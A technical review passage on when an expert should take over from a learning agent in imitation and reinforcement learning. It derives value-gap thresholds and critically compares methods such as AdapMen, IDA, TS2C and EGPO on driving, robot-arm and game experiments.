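In simulated household tasks, the gate was good at telling failing runs from successful ones. Li and colleagues scored it by averaging the share of failing runs it flagged and the share of successful runs it left alone. With the best settings, the gate scored at least 0.96 on each of four tasks, higher than any of the five rival gates. Settings chosen on three tasks together also worked on a fourth, where accuracy did not fall on average and alarms came about 7 per cent later. Settings chosen on a single task transferred less well.

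They then used one set of thresholds, chosen in simulation, on a real robot arm with human operators as experts. The table gives the percentage of attempts in which the robot succeeded by itself, before training and after two rounds of corrections. ThriftyDAgger hands over control in states that look unfamiliar or risky, and Diff-DAgger hands over control when the learner is uncertain about its action.

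| Task | Before | Reward-DAgger | ThriftyDAgger | Diff-DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack one block on another | 65 | 80 | 55 | 70 |
| Put a marker in a cup | 20 | 40 | 25 | 40 |
| Move bread from toaster to bowl | 35 | 45 | 50 | 30 |
| Take two objects out of a basket | 75 | 90 | 80 | 80 |

Each percentage comes from only 20 attempts, so the improvement in stacking is a change from 13 successes to 16, and chance could explain many of the differences between methods. The consistent gains across all four tasks are stronger evidence than any single row.

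Unlike Q_E, a progress score measures only what the robot has achieved so far, not what the expert could still achieve. The score may fall by 0.05 whether a towel is on the floor or a glass is broken. The gate also doesn't take the learner's next action into account, so it can respond only after something has gone wrong. At settings with 95 per cent accuracy, the average alarm on failing runs came between 30 and 45 per cent of the way through the time limit. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the method unsuitable for high-risk work or for failures that are hard to undo. For the simulated experiments with handovers, they also chose tasks on which their expert, another trained policy, could consistently recover from common failures. The method still needs an expert who can recover from the learner's failures, even though a progress model removes the need for a task-specific reward.

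### When the goal is unknown

The reward can also be missing because it depends on something only a person knows. *Shared Autonomy with IDA* (McMahan, Peng and colleagues, 2024) reverses the usual roles, with a human pilot in control most of the time and an artificial copilot that steps in. Only the pilot knows the goal. In the main test, a version of the game Lunar Lander, the goal is to land a spacecraft in one of nine possible zones.

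Interventional Diffusion Assistance, or IDA, compares the pilot's action a_p with the copilot's action a_c under every possible goal g. The copilot takes over only if

Q_E(s,a_c | g) > Q_E(s,a_p | g) for every g

The copilot steps in when an action is bad for all nine landing zones, such as tipping the spacecraft over, but leaves the pilot in control when an action may be right for one zone and wrong for another, such as steering left. The value estimates come from a Soft Actor-Critic expert that knew the goal during training. McMahan and colleagues trained the copilot, a separate model, on 10 million of the expert's decisions after removing the goal from the data.

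Eight people played the game under three conditions, without knowing which was which. They landed in the right zone in 14.0 per cent of attempts alone, 68.2 per cent with a copilot that constantly adjusted their actions, and 91.7 per cent with IDA. The constant copilot crashed less often than IDA, in 3.6 per cent of attempts against 8.2 per cent, but it often landed in the wrong place or hovered until time ran out. Participants also felt more in control with IDA.

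The rule has no threshold to tune because it considers only which action is better, not by how much. If the pilot's action is disastrous for eight goals and very slightly better for the ninth, the pilot keeps control, even if the ninth goal is unlikely. The copilot can also take over for a negligible gain if its action is better for every goal. Unanimity becomes harder to reach as the list of goals grows. In a simulated arm-reaching task, McMahan and colleagues found that IDA's performance declined slightly with more possible goals. They suggest weighting goals by how likely they are, which would bring back the question of how much expected loss to tolerate.

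### How errors weaken the guarantee

All of these sources give estimates. Let V̂ and Q̂ be the estimates of V_E and Q_E, and suppose that neither is ever wrong by more than e. The gate lets the learner act when V̂ − Q̂ ≤ ε. The true V_E can be as high as V̂ + e, and the true Q_E as low as Q̂ − e. So the true gap satisfies

V_E − Q_E ≤ (V̂ + e) − (Q̂ − e) ≤ ε + 2e

In the guarantee for the whole drive, ε + 2e replaces ε. With γ = 0.99, ε = 1 and e = 0.5, the largest permitted loss rises from 100 to 200. Errors also cause needless handovers. The gate can interrupt an action whose true gap is just above ε − 2e. That threshold is zero in this example, so the gate may block an action that is practically as good as the expert's. Lowering the gate's threshold to ε − 2e restores the original guarantee but causes more interruptions. If e is larger than ε/2, the lowered threshold is negative, and the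 learner may act only when its action looks better than the expert's.

The factor of 2 is a worst case, in which the two errors have opposite signs. If a critic rates everything on a particular road 10 points too high, both estimates rise by 10 and the gap between them stays the same. A gate can therefore work with a critic whose absolute values are poor, as long as the critic compares actions well within each state.

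Comparisons of V_E and Q_E are least reliable where the expert has little experience. In the earlier example, the learner proposes to pull out in front of a faster car, V_E is 80 and the true Q_E is −60. If the critic's data come from an expert who never does this, the network has to extrapolate from ordinary driving and may predict a Q_E of 79. The estimated gap would then be 1 instead of 140, and with a threshold of 1.2 the gate would let the learner pull out.

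A low average error offers little protection against this. If a critic is wrong by 0.1 in 999 decisions and by 139 in the remaining one, its average error is only about 0.24, but the bound requires an e that covers every decision the gate makes. Overestimates and underestimates also do not balance out, because rating an action too low mainly wastes some of the expert's time, while rating a dangerous action too high lets the learner carry it out. Errors also spread, because the training target for one state contains the estimate for the next. With γ = 0.99, about 90 per cent of an error can still be present in the estimate ten steps earlier.

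The remedy is to train the critic on states where something has gone wrong. McMahan and colleagues found that their critic did poorly on unfamiliar states until they started the expert's training runs from random situations, and Xue and colleagues add noise to the expert's driving for a similar reason. AggreVaTe goes further by targeting the learner's own mistakes. The learner drives into a bad state, the program tries an action there, and the expert shows how much it can still recover. These are the states where a gate will be used to decide whether the learner should hand over control, but collecting the data means letting some crashes happen, preferably in a simulator.

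## How large a loss should trigger a handover?

A gate that uses value estimates also needs a threshold, ε, for how large a loss justifies an intervention. If ε is 2, the expert steps in only to save more than 2 units of return. This makes sense if intervening has other drawbacks about as bad as losing 2 units of return. Those drawbacks can come from the expert's limited time, a fee for each question, or a learner that copies corrections badly. Most work on the problem assumes the expert is good enough to be worth matching.

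### Spending a budget of advice

An older version of the problem gives the expert a fixed number of chances to help. In the experiments of Torrey and Taylor (2013), in *Teaching on a Budget*, a trained program watches another program learn a game and may tell it which action to take, but only n times. The simplest plan, early advising, spends the budget in the first n states. Importance advising saves it for states where the choice of action matters most, measured as

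I(s) = maxₐ Q_E(s,a) − minₐ Q_E(s,a)

The expert gives advice whenever I(s) reaches a threshold t, until the budget runs out.

This measure ignores what the learner was about to do. Suppose the expert has one piece of advice left and t is 20. At a junction, braking is worth 80 and pulling out is worth −60, so the importance is 140 and the expert advises braking. The learner was going to brake anyway, so the advice gains nothing. A minute later, the learner is about to miss its exit. Missing it is worth 50 and taking it is worth 80, so advice would have gained 30, but the expert has none left.

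Mistake correcting fixes this by having the learner announce its action in advance. The expert advises only if the state is important and the announced action differs from the one the expert would take. In the example, the expert gives no advice at the junction and saves it for the exit. When the learner cannot announce its actions, predictive advising trains a classifier to predict them from the learner's past choices.

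Mistake correcting still ignores the size of the mistake. If the learner plans to brake slightly late at the junction, with a Q_E of 79.8, the state is important and the actions differ, so the expert uses up advice to save 0.2. The value gap avoids this waste because it measures the loss from the proposed action. For an expert that always picks its highest-valued action, the gap is at most the importance I(s), and it equals I(s) when the learner proposes the action the expert values least.

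Torrey and Taylor tested these plans on Pac-Man with a budget of 1,000 pieces of advice, about half the steps in one well-played game. When expert and learner both used the better of two descriptions of the game, early advising gave no detectable benefit. Importance advising sped up learning, and mistake correcting sped it up more. The best importance-advising expert spread its advice over about 20 games, and the best mistake-correcting expert over about 100. The differences were smaller in Mountain Car, a simpler task in which an underpowered car must rock its way up a hill. Each learning curve averages at least 30 runs, but the paper reports only the best of ten thresholds for each expert-learner pair. Early advising had no threshold to tune, so the comparison favours the other two methods.

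Later work refined the measure of importance but still left out the learner's choice. Taylor, Carboni and colleagues (2014), in *Reinforcement Learning Agents Providing Advice in Complex Video Games*, point out that the range of values is the same whether one action is terrible or half of them are, and propose using the variance or the average deviation instead. Grushin, Woods and colleagues (2024), in *Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning*, measure how much return a program would lose if its next n actions were random, and use the gap between its best and worst actions as a quick proxy. In the Atari game Beamrider, the 5 per cent of moments with the least room for error contained 47 per cent of the program's losses. A supervisor can use this measure to decide when to pay attention, but not whether to override the next action.

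Advice budgets have returned now that the adviser may be a language model that costs money to call. In *Certified Predictive Value-of-Advice Gating*, Shihab, Swaqeeb and Al Ahsan (2026) use a gate that predicts what the adviser might reply and how much each reply would improve the outcome. The learner asks only if a cautious estimate of that improvement exceeds the price of the call. They tested the gate on two tasks in BabyAI, a simulated grid where an agent follows simple instructions, with 20 runs per method. On one task, the average return was 0.093 without advice, 0.056 when the learner always asked a small adviser, and 0.122 with the gate. The learner made 75 calls with the gate, compared with 3,408 when it always asked. The gate did not help on the other task.

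Most of that gain came from asking rarely, not from asking at the right moments. Shihab and colleagues found that a simple schedule with the same number of calls, all made early, did about as well as the gate on both tasks. In a small artificial problem where they could compute exact values, the gate's calls were well timed and closed 47 per cent of the gap between no advice and ideal advice. A good threshold cannot make up for poor value estimates, and any gate should have to outperform early advising that uses the same number of calls.

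### What a correction costs

Liu and colleagues derive a threshold without including a penalty for using the expert's time. Their method, AdapMen (short for "active adaptive expert involvement"), is based on the observation that great players are not always great coaches. They therefore look for the mixed policy that would produce the best learner, even if it differs from the expert's own policy.

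The learner trains only on the steps where the expert took over. After training, it still fails to copy the expert on a share ε_b of those steps. Write π_L for the learner after training. The teaching problem is to choose π_mix so that the learner's shortfall, J(π_E) − J(π_L), is as small as possible. The shortfall splits into two parts:

J(π_E) − J(π_L) = [J(π_E) − J(π_mix)] + [J(π_mix) − J(π_L)]

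By the performance difference lemma, the first bracket is the sum of the value gaps at the steps where the learner kept control. The second bracket is the loss when the learner later drives alone and fails to reproduce the expert's corrections. Liu and colleagues assume that training changes nothing in states where the expert did not step in, so this loss arises only in states where the expert did. The learner makes a mistake in those states with probability ε_b, and each mistake reduces value by at most Δ, the highest possible action value.

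Each state therefore offers a choice between two costs. Leaving the learner in control costs the value gap, and handing over costs up to Δε_b. Choosing the smaller cost gives the rule:

hand over if V_E(s) − Σₐ π_L(a | s) Q_E(s,a) ≥ Δε_b

where π_L is the learner before the new round of training. If Δ is 100 and ε_b is 0.02, the threshold is 2. A fault that costs 0.5 is then not worth correcting, because the learner might botch the correction and lose more. The worse the learner is at copying, the larger a fault must be before it pays to correct it.

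The argument supports the rule but does not prove it optimal. It assumes that the car visits the same states whichever gate is used, but a different gate would lead the car to different states. It also assumes that every copying error causes the maximum loss, Δ, which a designer rarely knows. Liu and colleagues therefore keep the form of the rule but choose the threshold another way.

### Balancing tolerance against copying errors

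For a task of H steps with rewards between 0 and 1, they prove that

J(π_E) − J(π_L) ≤ εH + δε_bH²

The tolerance term, εH, accounts for mistakes too small to trigger a handover. There can be up to H of them, and each lowers the return by at most ε. The copying term, δε_bH², accounts for the expert's corrections that the learner fails to copy. The expert takes over on a share δ of the H steps, and the learner miscopies a share ε_b of those, which makes δε_bH mistakes. Each can lower the return by up to H, which is the whole return.

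Raising ε leaves more faults uncorrected but means the learner must copy fewer corrections. Suppose a task has 100 steps, the learner miscopies 1 per cent of corrections, and the value gaps follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 0.05. The share of gaps above ε is then e^(−ε/0.05). If the distribution stays the same as ε changes, the bound depends on ε as follows.

| Threshold ε | Share handed over δ | Tolerance term | Copying term | Bound on loss |
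|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.05 | 0.37 | 5 | 37 | 42 |
| 0.11 | 0.11 | 11 | 11 | 22 |
| 0.15 | 0.05 | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| 0.30 | 0.002 | 30 | 0.2 | 30 |

When ε is zero, the bound equals the entire available return, so it guarantees nothing. At the best threshold, about 0.15, it guarantees that the learner loses at most 20.

Liu and colleagues describe behaviour cloning as the case where ε is 0 and δ is 1. Strictly, a gate with a zero threshold still leaves the learner in control wherever its action is no worse than the expert's, so δ can be well below 1. The comparison also overstates the gate's advantage, because Foster and colleagues later showed that cloning can avoid error that grows with the square of the horizon when the expert is deterministic, and the theory behind AdapMen assumes a deterministic expert.

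The bound also assumes that training does not change the learner's behavior wherever the expert did not step in. This assumption does not hold for a neural network, because training it on corrections at junctions may also change how it steers on quiet roads.

### When the squared horizon disappears

The copying term still contains H², so AdapMen's bound grows quadratically unless δ shrinks as tasks get longer. In the example, doubling the task to 200 steps raises the bound from 100 to 400 when ε is zero. If ε is instead set to its best value for each length, it rises only from 0.15 to 0.18, and the bound rises from 20 to 47. A small increase in ε is enough to limit the bound's growth because large gaps are exponentially rare.

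The general condition is that the probability of a gap larger than x must fall at least exponentially as x grows (the gap is "sub-exponential"), with both the average gap and the scale of the exponential of order ε_b. A threshold of about ε_b log H then reduces δ to about 1/H. The copying term becomes ε_bH, and the whole bound is proportional to ε_bH up to a logarithmic factor.

DAgger's guarantee depends on the largest gap that any action can cause, so one dangerous state can make it too weak to be useful. AdapMen's condition tolerates a few large gaps if they are rare enough, but it can still fail when the learner risks a crash. Suppose the learner would cause a crash on 2 per cent of steps, losing nearly the whole return each time. A high threshold lets these crashes happen, but any threshold low enough to prevent them leaves δ at 0.02 or more, so the copying term again grows with the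 square of H.

The condition on scale is also demanding. If a learner's gap is 1 on one step in a hundred and 0 elsewhere, the average gap is 0.01 but the standard deviation is about 0.1. As these mistakes become rarer, the standard deviation shrinks only with the square root of their frequency. The condition therefore suits a learner that is slightly wrong at every step better than one that is usually right and occasionally wrong.

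Liu and colleagues checked the condition by plotting the gaps at the start and end of training in a driving simulator and six Atari games. In every case, the tail of the distribution lay below an exponential curve. This result supports the condition for ordinary mistakes, but a smoothed plot is a poor way to detect rare disasters.

### Resetting the threshold during training

A designer does not know the gap distribution in advance, and it changes as the learner improves. AdapMen therefore aims to make the tolerance and copying terms equal, which happens when

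ε = δε_bH

The program measures δ as the recent share of steps on which the expert took over, and ε_b as the learner's error on the stored corrections. It uses both to set the threshold for the next round. With 100 steps, a δ of 0.2 and an ε_b of 0.05, the threshold is 1. If the learner improves and these fall to 0.05 and 0.02, the threshold drops to 0.1. Moderate faults therefore don't trigger a handover while the learner is a beginner, and the gate becomes stricter as those faults disappear.

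Making the two terms equal brings the bound close to its minimum, though not exactly to it. If δ falls smoothly as ε rises, any other threshold makes at least one term larger, so the smallest total is at least half the total when the terms are equal. In the table, the total is 22 when the terms are equal and 20 at the best threshold.

Reaching the balance can be harder, because the program uses the last round's δ to set the next round's threshold. In the worked example ε_bH is 1, so each new threshold equals the last δ. If the learner doesn't change, a threshold that starts at 0.15 would go to 0.05, then 0.37, then almost zero. Liu and colleagues assume that δ and ε_b change slowly, but even then the rule can overshoot. Moving the threshold only part of the way at each reset would reduce the overshoot.

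The formula also leaves some choices to the designer. It assumes a reward of at most 1 per step, so a task with larger rewards needs a proportionally larger threshold. It also requires a value for H. Liu and colleagues set H to 100 in all their experiments, although the five expert drives in their appendix averaged 270 steps. In practice H was a setting they chose, which weakens their claim that the method tunes itself.

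For continuous actions such as steering angles, the learner never matches the expert exactly, so the error rate would always be 1. The paper proves that the bound also holds if ε_b measures total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any set of actions. This distance is hard to compute, so the program uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, another standard measure of difference, as if it were an upper bound on the distance. But when the differences are small, the divergence can be smaller than the distance. For example, the distance can be 0.07 when the divergence is 0.01. The threshold can then be too low, which mainly causes extra handovers.

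### Without a value function

If no value function is available, AdapMen replaces the value gap at step h with an upper bound on it:

D_TV(π_E, π_L) × (H − h)

where D_TV is the total variation distance between the two policies in the current state and H − h is the number of steps left. With H at 100 and ε at 1, a distance of 0.02 triggers a handover at step 10, where the product is 1.8, but not at step 90, where it is 0.2.

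The gate still catches every gap above ε, because the product is never smaller than the true gap. But it also raises more false alarms, which increase δ and therefore the copying term. Using the product also turns the gate back into a disagreement gate, with a cutoff of ε/(H − h) that loosens as time runs out. If both policies are deterministic, the distance is 1 whenever they differ, so the gate blocks every departure from the expert until almost the end.

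This mostly wastes the expert's time when the expert is good, but it blocks improvement when the expert is poor, as in the overtaking example of Xue and colleagues. If staying behind the slow vehicle is worth 80 and overtaking is worth 90, the value gap is −10 and a value gate lets the learner overtake. The substitute is never negative and equals 60 with 60 steps left, so the expert takes over.

Even with exact values, AdapMen best suits an expert whose performance is worth matching. Its learner trains only on the expert's corrections, so training doesn't encourage it to look for actions better than the expert's, although the gate would allow them. An advice budget limits the harm from a weak expert because the advice eventually stops. In one of Torrey and Taylor's Pac-Man tests, corrections from a weaker expert helped a learner learn faster, and the learner later outperformed that expert.

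Cai and colleagues also designed a gate, the Adaptive Intervention Mechanism, to adapt as the learner changes, without using a reward. They train a critic to output −1 for the actions a human took and +1 for learner actions that differ too much from them. Training spreads these scores to earlier states, so the gate can request help before the learner goes wrong. As the learner comes to match the human, the scores fall and the gate makes fewer requests. They report a 40 per cent improvement over ThriftyDAgger in takeover cost and learning efficiency. However, the critic's scores measure expected disagreement, not lost reward, so this gate has the same weakness with a poor expert.

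### How well AdapMen works

Liu and colleagues tested AdapMen in MetaDrive, a driving simulator, with a trained expert whose critic supplied the values. After 30,000 steps, they evaluated the learners on 20 randomly chosen scenarios. AdapMen had the highest return and success rate of the five methods and used fewer expert actions than DAgger, which records one at every step. Behaviour cloning came next, ahead of DAgger and EnsembleDAgger. ValueDICE, which trains the learner to reproduce the expert's overall pattern of states and actions, did worst.

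The version that used policy distance instead of values did about as well as the original, so the experiment gives no evidence that values work better than scaled disagreement when the expert is competent. The gains could also come from the changing threshold or from training only on corrections, and none of the reported comparisons keeps the threshold fixed.

AdapMen beat behaviour cloning, DAgger and ValueDICE in five of six randomly chosen Atari games, and in Qbert it was the only method that learned from the expert. None of the other three methods uses a gate to decide who acts, so the results show that selective intervention can help, but not which rule is best. The experts' scores also varied widely. Over 100 runs, for example, the Ms. Pac-Man expert averaged 1,619 points with a standard deviation of 2,073.

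In an appendix, Liu and colleagues tested the case where the expert has no critic. They trained a critic on one to five recorded expert drives, 1,351 steps in total, using Conservative Q-Learning, an algorithm designed to give low values to actions missing from the data. The table shows average returns over five training runs.

| Method | Average return | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| AdapMen, expert's own critic | 496.6 | 13.0 |
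| AdapMen, critic fitted to recordings | 396.7 | 17.2 |
| Behaviour cloning | 376.2 | 4.8 |
| DAgger | 366.2 | 7.1 |
| EnsembleDAgger | 197.1 | 3.7 |

Without the critic that came with the expert, AdapMen's return fell by a fifth, which the paper calls "little performance degradation". Its lead over behaviour cloning shrank from 120 to about 20, so most of its advantage in this task depended on that critic.

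In the final experiment, a person replaced the trained expert in MetaDrive for 10,000 steps. Every method did worse than before, and the return from behaviour cloning fell by 75 per cent. AdapMen again performed best. HG-DAgger, in which the person decides when to take over, did only slightly better than behaviour cloning and used more expert actions than AdapMen. Liu and colleagues conclude that human teaching is unreliable and that an objective rule is important.

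One driver is too little evidence for that conclusion. Training also lasted only a third as long as with the trained expert, which may explain part of the decline. The paper does not explain which values the gate used. A person has no critic and no action probabilities from which to compute a policy distance. If the gate kept the trained expert's critic, its values estimated how well that expert, rather than the person, would do after taking over.

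## What changes when the expert is suboptimal?

When the expert is optimal, no action has a Q_E above V_E. The value gap, V_E − Q_E, is then never negative, so the learner can at best match the expert, and raising the threshold above zero only lets through worse actions. When the expert is suboptimal, some actions have a Q_E above V_E. Their gap is negative, so the gate lets the learner take them.

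If any policy can beat the expert, some actions must have Q_E greater than V_E. By the performance difference lemma, the better policy's return equals the expert's return plus the discounted sum of Q_E − V_E over the better policy's drives. Since the better policy's return is higher, that sum is positive, so at least one of its terms must be positive.

The expert in the earlier example always follows the vehicle ahead, and its V_E is 10. If the learner can also overtake, with a Q_E of 12, the gap is 10 − 12 = −2. A value gate with a threshold of zero or more then lets the learner overtake, while a disagreement gate stops it because the expert never overtakes. The example treats overtaking as a single action, after which the expert takes over. Real overtaking takes many steps, and its Q_E would be lower if the expert were likely to brake halfway through.

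### From single gains to a better policy

Q_E assumes that the expert drives after the overtaking action, but under the gate the learner may act again. The policy improvement theorem shows that the gain survives this. It requires that in every state the mixed policy's actions have an average Q_E of at least V_E. A value gate with ε = 0 meets the condition, because the average equals V_E wherever the expert acts and the gate lets the learner act only where its average is at least as high. It follows that

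V_E(s₀) ≤ 𝔼[r₀ + γV_E(s₁)] ≤ 𝔼[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²V_E(s₂)] ≤ …

With each inequality, the mixed policy drives for one more step before the expert takes over, which never lowers the expected return. Extending this to the whole drive gives the mixed policy's value. If the car sometimes reaches a state where the learner raises the expected return by overtaking, the mixed policy is strictly better than the expert.

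The gains also add up. Suppose the car overtakes one slow vehicle at the start of the drive and another ten steps later, gaining 2 each time. With γ = 0.9, the expected return is 10 + 2 + 0.9¹⁰ × 2, or about 12.7.

With a positive threshold, the learner can lose what it has gained without triggering the gate. If ε is 1 and the learner gives up 0.5 on every step after the first overtaking, those losses total 0.5 × 0.9/0.1 = 4.5. The return is then 10 + 2 − 4.5 = 7.5, which is worse than the expert's.

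### Why a disagreement gate imposes a ceiling

A disagreement gate keeps the mixed policy's actions close to the expert's. Policies that nearly always act alike earn similar returns, so the gate limits both how far the mixed policy can fall below the expert and how far it can rise above it. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ is 0.9, so that no drive can return more than 10, and a cautious expert earns 6. If the gate lets the learner act only where it puts at most 1 per cent of its probability on actions different from the expert's, the return can differ from the expert's by at most 0.01/(1 − 0.9)² = 1. The mixed policy then earns between 5 and 7, even if a bolder driver could earn 9.

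The gate of Peng and colleagues is looser, because it allows any action that the expert would take often enough. Suppose the expert follows nine times in ten and overtakes once in ten, and overtaking is the better choice. With a cutoff of 0.05, the learner can beat the expert by overtaking every time, but with a cutoff of 0.2 it is not allowed to overtake at all. The learner's best possible performance under this gate therefore depends on how varied the expert's behaviour is, and an expert that is both poor and consistent leaves the least room for improvement.

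A two-sided bound does not by itself show that a gate is restrictive. *Safety-Regulated Transfer Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Teacher Guidance* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves such a bound for a lane-changing car whose gate responds to short distances between vehicles. The proof depends only on the share of the disagreement that falls on steps where the expert acts and on a minimum probability that the learner gives to every action. Because it doesn't use the gate's rule, a value gate would satisfy the same inequality.

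The bound is also very wide. With Huang and colleagues' five actions and γ = 0.99, it rules out some returns only if more than 99.4 per cent of the disagreement falls on steps where the expert is in control. They state that their result does not guarantee improvement.

The key factor is whether the gate's rule keeps the learner's policy close to the expert's. A disagreement gate does this by design, but a value gate limits only losses in value, so the learner can depart from the expert by any amount when doing so increases value.

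Without a ceiling on its performance, the learner can outperform the expert, but it won't necessarily do so. A learner that copies the expert exactly never triggers a value gate and gets the same return as the expert. It can do better only if something in its training makes it try overtaking and then prefer it.

### The floor follows the expert

The lower bound on the mixed policy's return is J(π_E) minus the permitted loss, so it falls as the expert gets worse. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, the permitted loss is at most 1. If the expert's return is 10, 6 or 2, the mixed policy's return is therefore at least 9, 5 or 1, respectively.

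This contradicts part of Xue and colleagues' abstract, which describes exploration and a safety guarantee "without being affected by the teacher's own performance". The guarantee in their theorem depends on the expert's return, and their separate bound on accidents depends on the expert's accidents. The claim makes more sense as a description of how well the learner drives after training, which the theorem doesn't cover.

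A different gate can guarantee a minimum performance that doesn't depend on the expert alone. In *Policy Optimization under Imperfect Human Interactions with Agent-Gated Shared Autonomy*, Xue, An and Yan train a separate model, the gating agent, to choose between human and learner by predicting the long-term result of each choice. The gating agent could always choose the human or always choose the learner, so a perfect one does at least as well as the better of the two. Their method, AGSA, has a guarantee of this form, reduced to account for errors in the reward model from which the gating agent learns.

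The guarantee allows a loss of up to 2e/(1−γ)², where e is the largest error in the predicted reward for one step. With γ = 0.99, an error of 0.01 allows a loss of 200. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no policy can earn a discounted total of more than 100, so the guarantee rules nothing out.

Another remedy is to rely on a different controller for a minimum level of performance. *Trustworthy Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) combines human feedback with a physics-based driving model, which is meant to keep performance above a minimum when the feedback gets worse. That minimum is only as good as the physics model, so this helps only where someone can write down an adequate one.

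### How TS2C trains a learner

Xue and colleagues built their value gate into a training method called Teacher-Student Shared Control, or TS2C. It works as follows:

1. The expert drives for 50,000 steps with random noise added to its actions. The program stores each state, action, reward and next state.
2. Ten critics train on these drives to estimate Q_E. They have the same design but start from different random weights.
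3. The learner begins to drive under the gate. At each step, every critic estimates the average value of the expert's actions and of the learner's.
4. The expert takes over if the average estimated gap exceeds 1.2, or if the variance of the critics' estimates for the learner exceeds 2.5.
5. The program stores the result of whichever action the car carried out. If the gate will hand over at the next step, it subtracts 1 from the reward.
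6. The learner trains on the stored steps with Soft Actor-Critic, which can use data from any driver, and the cycle repeats from step 3.

The variance test covers states where the critics' value estimates are too uncertain. It is fairly tolerant, since a variance of 2.5 is a standard deviation of about 1.6, which is larger than the value threshold.

The penalty in step 5 discourages the learner from relying on rescues. The learner has its own critic, which trains towards

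r − λI(s′) + γQ(s′,a′)

plus a bonus for randomness. Here λ is 1, and I(s′) is 1 if the gate hands over in the next state and 0 otherwise. The next action a′ comes from the mixed policy, so the critic counts the expert's rescues among the learner's own prospects. With γ = 0.99, a learner that causes a handover at every step forfeits about 100 in discounted reward.

When Peng and colleagues removed the limit on interventions from their method, EGPO, the car learned to drive straight at the edge of the road. It completed none of its test drives without the expert.

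Xue and colleagues prove a theorem in their appendix that gives another reason to keep interventions rare. The return of the mixed policy can differ from that of the learner driving alone by an amount that grows with how often the expert steps in and how differently the expert and learner act in those situations. The mixed policy may therefore perform well even if the learner alone would perform poorly, but the possible gap shrinks as interventions become rarer.

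In the published algorithm, the ten critics stop training when the warm-up ends, so the gate's estimates don't improve when the learner later succeeds at something like overtaking. The estimates depend on what the expert's noisy driving revealed during the warm-up. If it revealed little about overtaking, the critics' estimates may differ enough that the gate returns control to the expert, or they may agree on a wrong value. Continuing to train the critics on the learner's drives could help, because their training target needs only the action taken, its reward, the next state and the expert's action there.

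### Results with strong and weak experts

Xue and colleagues ran most of their tests in MetaDrive. The learner trained on 100 road scenes and then drove alone on 50 scenes it had not seen, so it could not succeed by memorising the expert's routes. The reward depended on speed and distance, with a bonus for arriving. The high-, medium- and low-performing experts were copies saved at three stages of one training run of PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. They trained each method four times, with different random seeds.

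TS2C's learner reached a high return within 200,000 steps with all three experts, and it outperformed the imperfect ones. Learners trained with EGPO or importance advising did much worse when the expert was medium or low. TS2C's learner also crashed and left the lane fewer times during training than either of them. With the medium expert, it achieved a higher return than PPO, Soft Actor-Critic and behaviour cloning.

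This test used a weak version of importance advising for comparison. Torrey and Taylor's original compares the values of the best and worst available actions. Because steering is continuous, Xue and colleagues sampled ten actions from the expert's own policy and compared the highest and lowest values among those. If the expert always steers the same way in a given state, the difference is zero, even beside a cliff, where another action could be disastrous.

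Earlier tests of EGPO support the same conclusion, although three of the four researchers who ran them also worked on TS2C. Peng and colleagues used experts that completed 60 and 30 per cent of drives, and the weaker experts produced learners with lower returns and more accidents during training. They suspected that an immature expert intervenes chaotically and confuses the learner's exploration.

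Xue and colleagues repeated the comparison with experts trained by PPO, Soft Actor-Critic and behaviour cloning. TS2C's learner surpassed each of these experts, but EGPO did very poorly with the Soft Actor-Critic expert. That expert was less random than the PPO one, so it gave most of the learner's proposed actions a low probability and the gate kept interrupting. The expert's consistency again limited how well the learner could do, even though the learner's actions were no more dangerous.

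The comparison also included three non-driving tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator: balancing a pendulum, controlling a one-legged hopper, and controlling a two-legged walker. TS2C beat Soft Actor-Critic on all three. EGPO was the best method on the pendulum but struggled on the other two.

Xue and colleagues attribute the pendulum result to the task's single control, which keeps the best action close to the imperfect expert's. A disagreement gate allows the small correction that is needed. In the walking tasks, the good actions are further from the expert's. This explanation is plausible, but with three tasks we can't tell whether the number of controls or some other difference between the tasks caused the result. The explanation still suggests that a disagreement gate can be the better choice when an expert is only slightly wrong.

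The intervention rate also dropped quickly under TS2C once the learner began to drive, while it stayed high under EGPO. TS2C's rate was low partly because Xue and colleagues picked thresholds that kept the average below 5 per cent. They say the exact value threshold hardly affects performance, but the ablation they cite is labelled as varying the variance threshold.

### How much is due to the gate?

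Besides using a different gate from TS2C, EGPO trains its critic with an extra term from Conservative Q-Learning. In states where the expert intervened, this term raises the estimated value of the expert's action and lowers that of the learner's. This pushes the learner towards the expert's actions even when the gate would allow others. Part of EGPO's poor result with a weak expert could therefore come from this term rather than from its gate.

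Peng and colleagues measured how much several parts of EGPO contribute when the expert is strong. The table shows how well the learner drove alone on unseen roads, averaged over five runs.

| Version of EGPO | Average return | Drives completed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 388 | 85 |
| Without the term favouring the expert's actions | 378 | 80 |
| Without task reward | 380 | 79 |
| Without the limit on interventions | 38 | 0 |

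Removing either the extra term or the task reward lowered both scores by roughly one standard deviation across runs, which is only weak evidence that either matters. A learner with a good expert can do well without the task reward, because avoiding interventions and favouring the expert's actions already teach it to drive. If the expert were poor, the same signals would teach it to drive poorly, and it would need the task reward to learn that overtaking increases reward.

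The most relevant evidence on the gate is an ablation in which Xue and colleagues replaced TS2C's value gate with a disagreement gate, and performance was poor. So training on reward was not enough when the gate kept blocking the actions that would have earned it. Removing the penalty for interventions or changing the ensemble of critics also hurt performance.

These results support the value gate but don't show how much of the gain comes from it. No ablation replaced it with a gate that intervenes equally often but at random, so it's unclear whether the timing of interventions matters or only their number. The warm-up data also complicates the comparison with Soft Actor-Critic. The published algorithm stores the warm-up drives in the memory the learner later trains from, so TS2C's learner can use 50,000 steps of expert driving that an unaided learner never gets.

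AGSA compares gates more cleanly, though in a different kind of training. Its learner gets no task reward and doesn't train on the human's actions. It receives −1 for an action that leads directly to a handover and 0 for its other actions. Xue, An and Yan kept this training fixed and changed only the gate. One replacement gate predicted failures by imitating earlier human decisions to intervene, and the other handed over when an ensemble was uncertain. The table shows the learners' scores in three simulated walking and running tasks, averaged over low-, medium- and high-performing experts. A score of 100 matches a strong reference policy.

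| Task | AGSA's gate | Failure prediction | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 94 | 90 | 81 |
| Walker2d | 118 | 6 | 18 |
| HalfCheetah | 87 | 77 | 22 |

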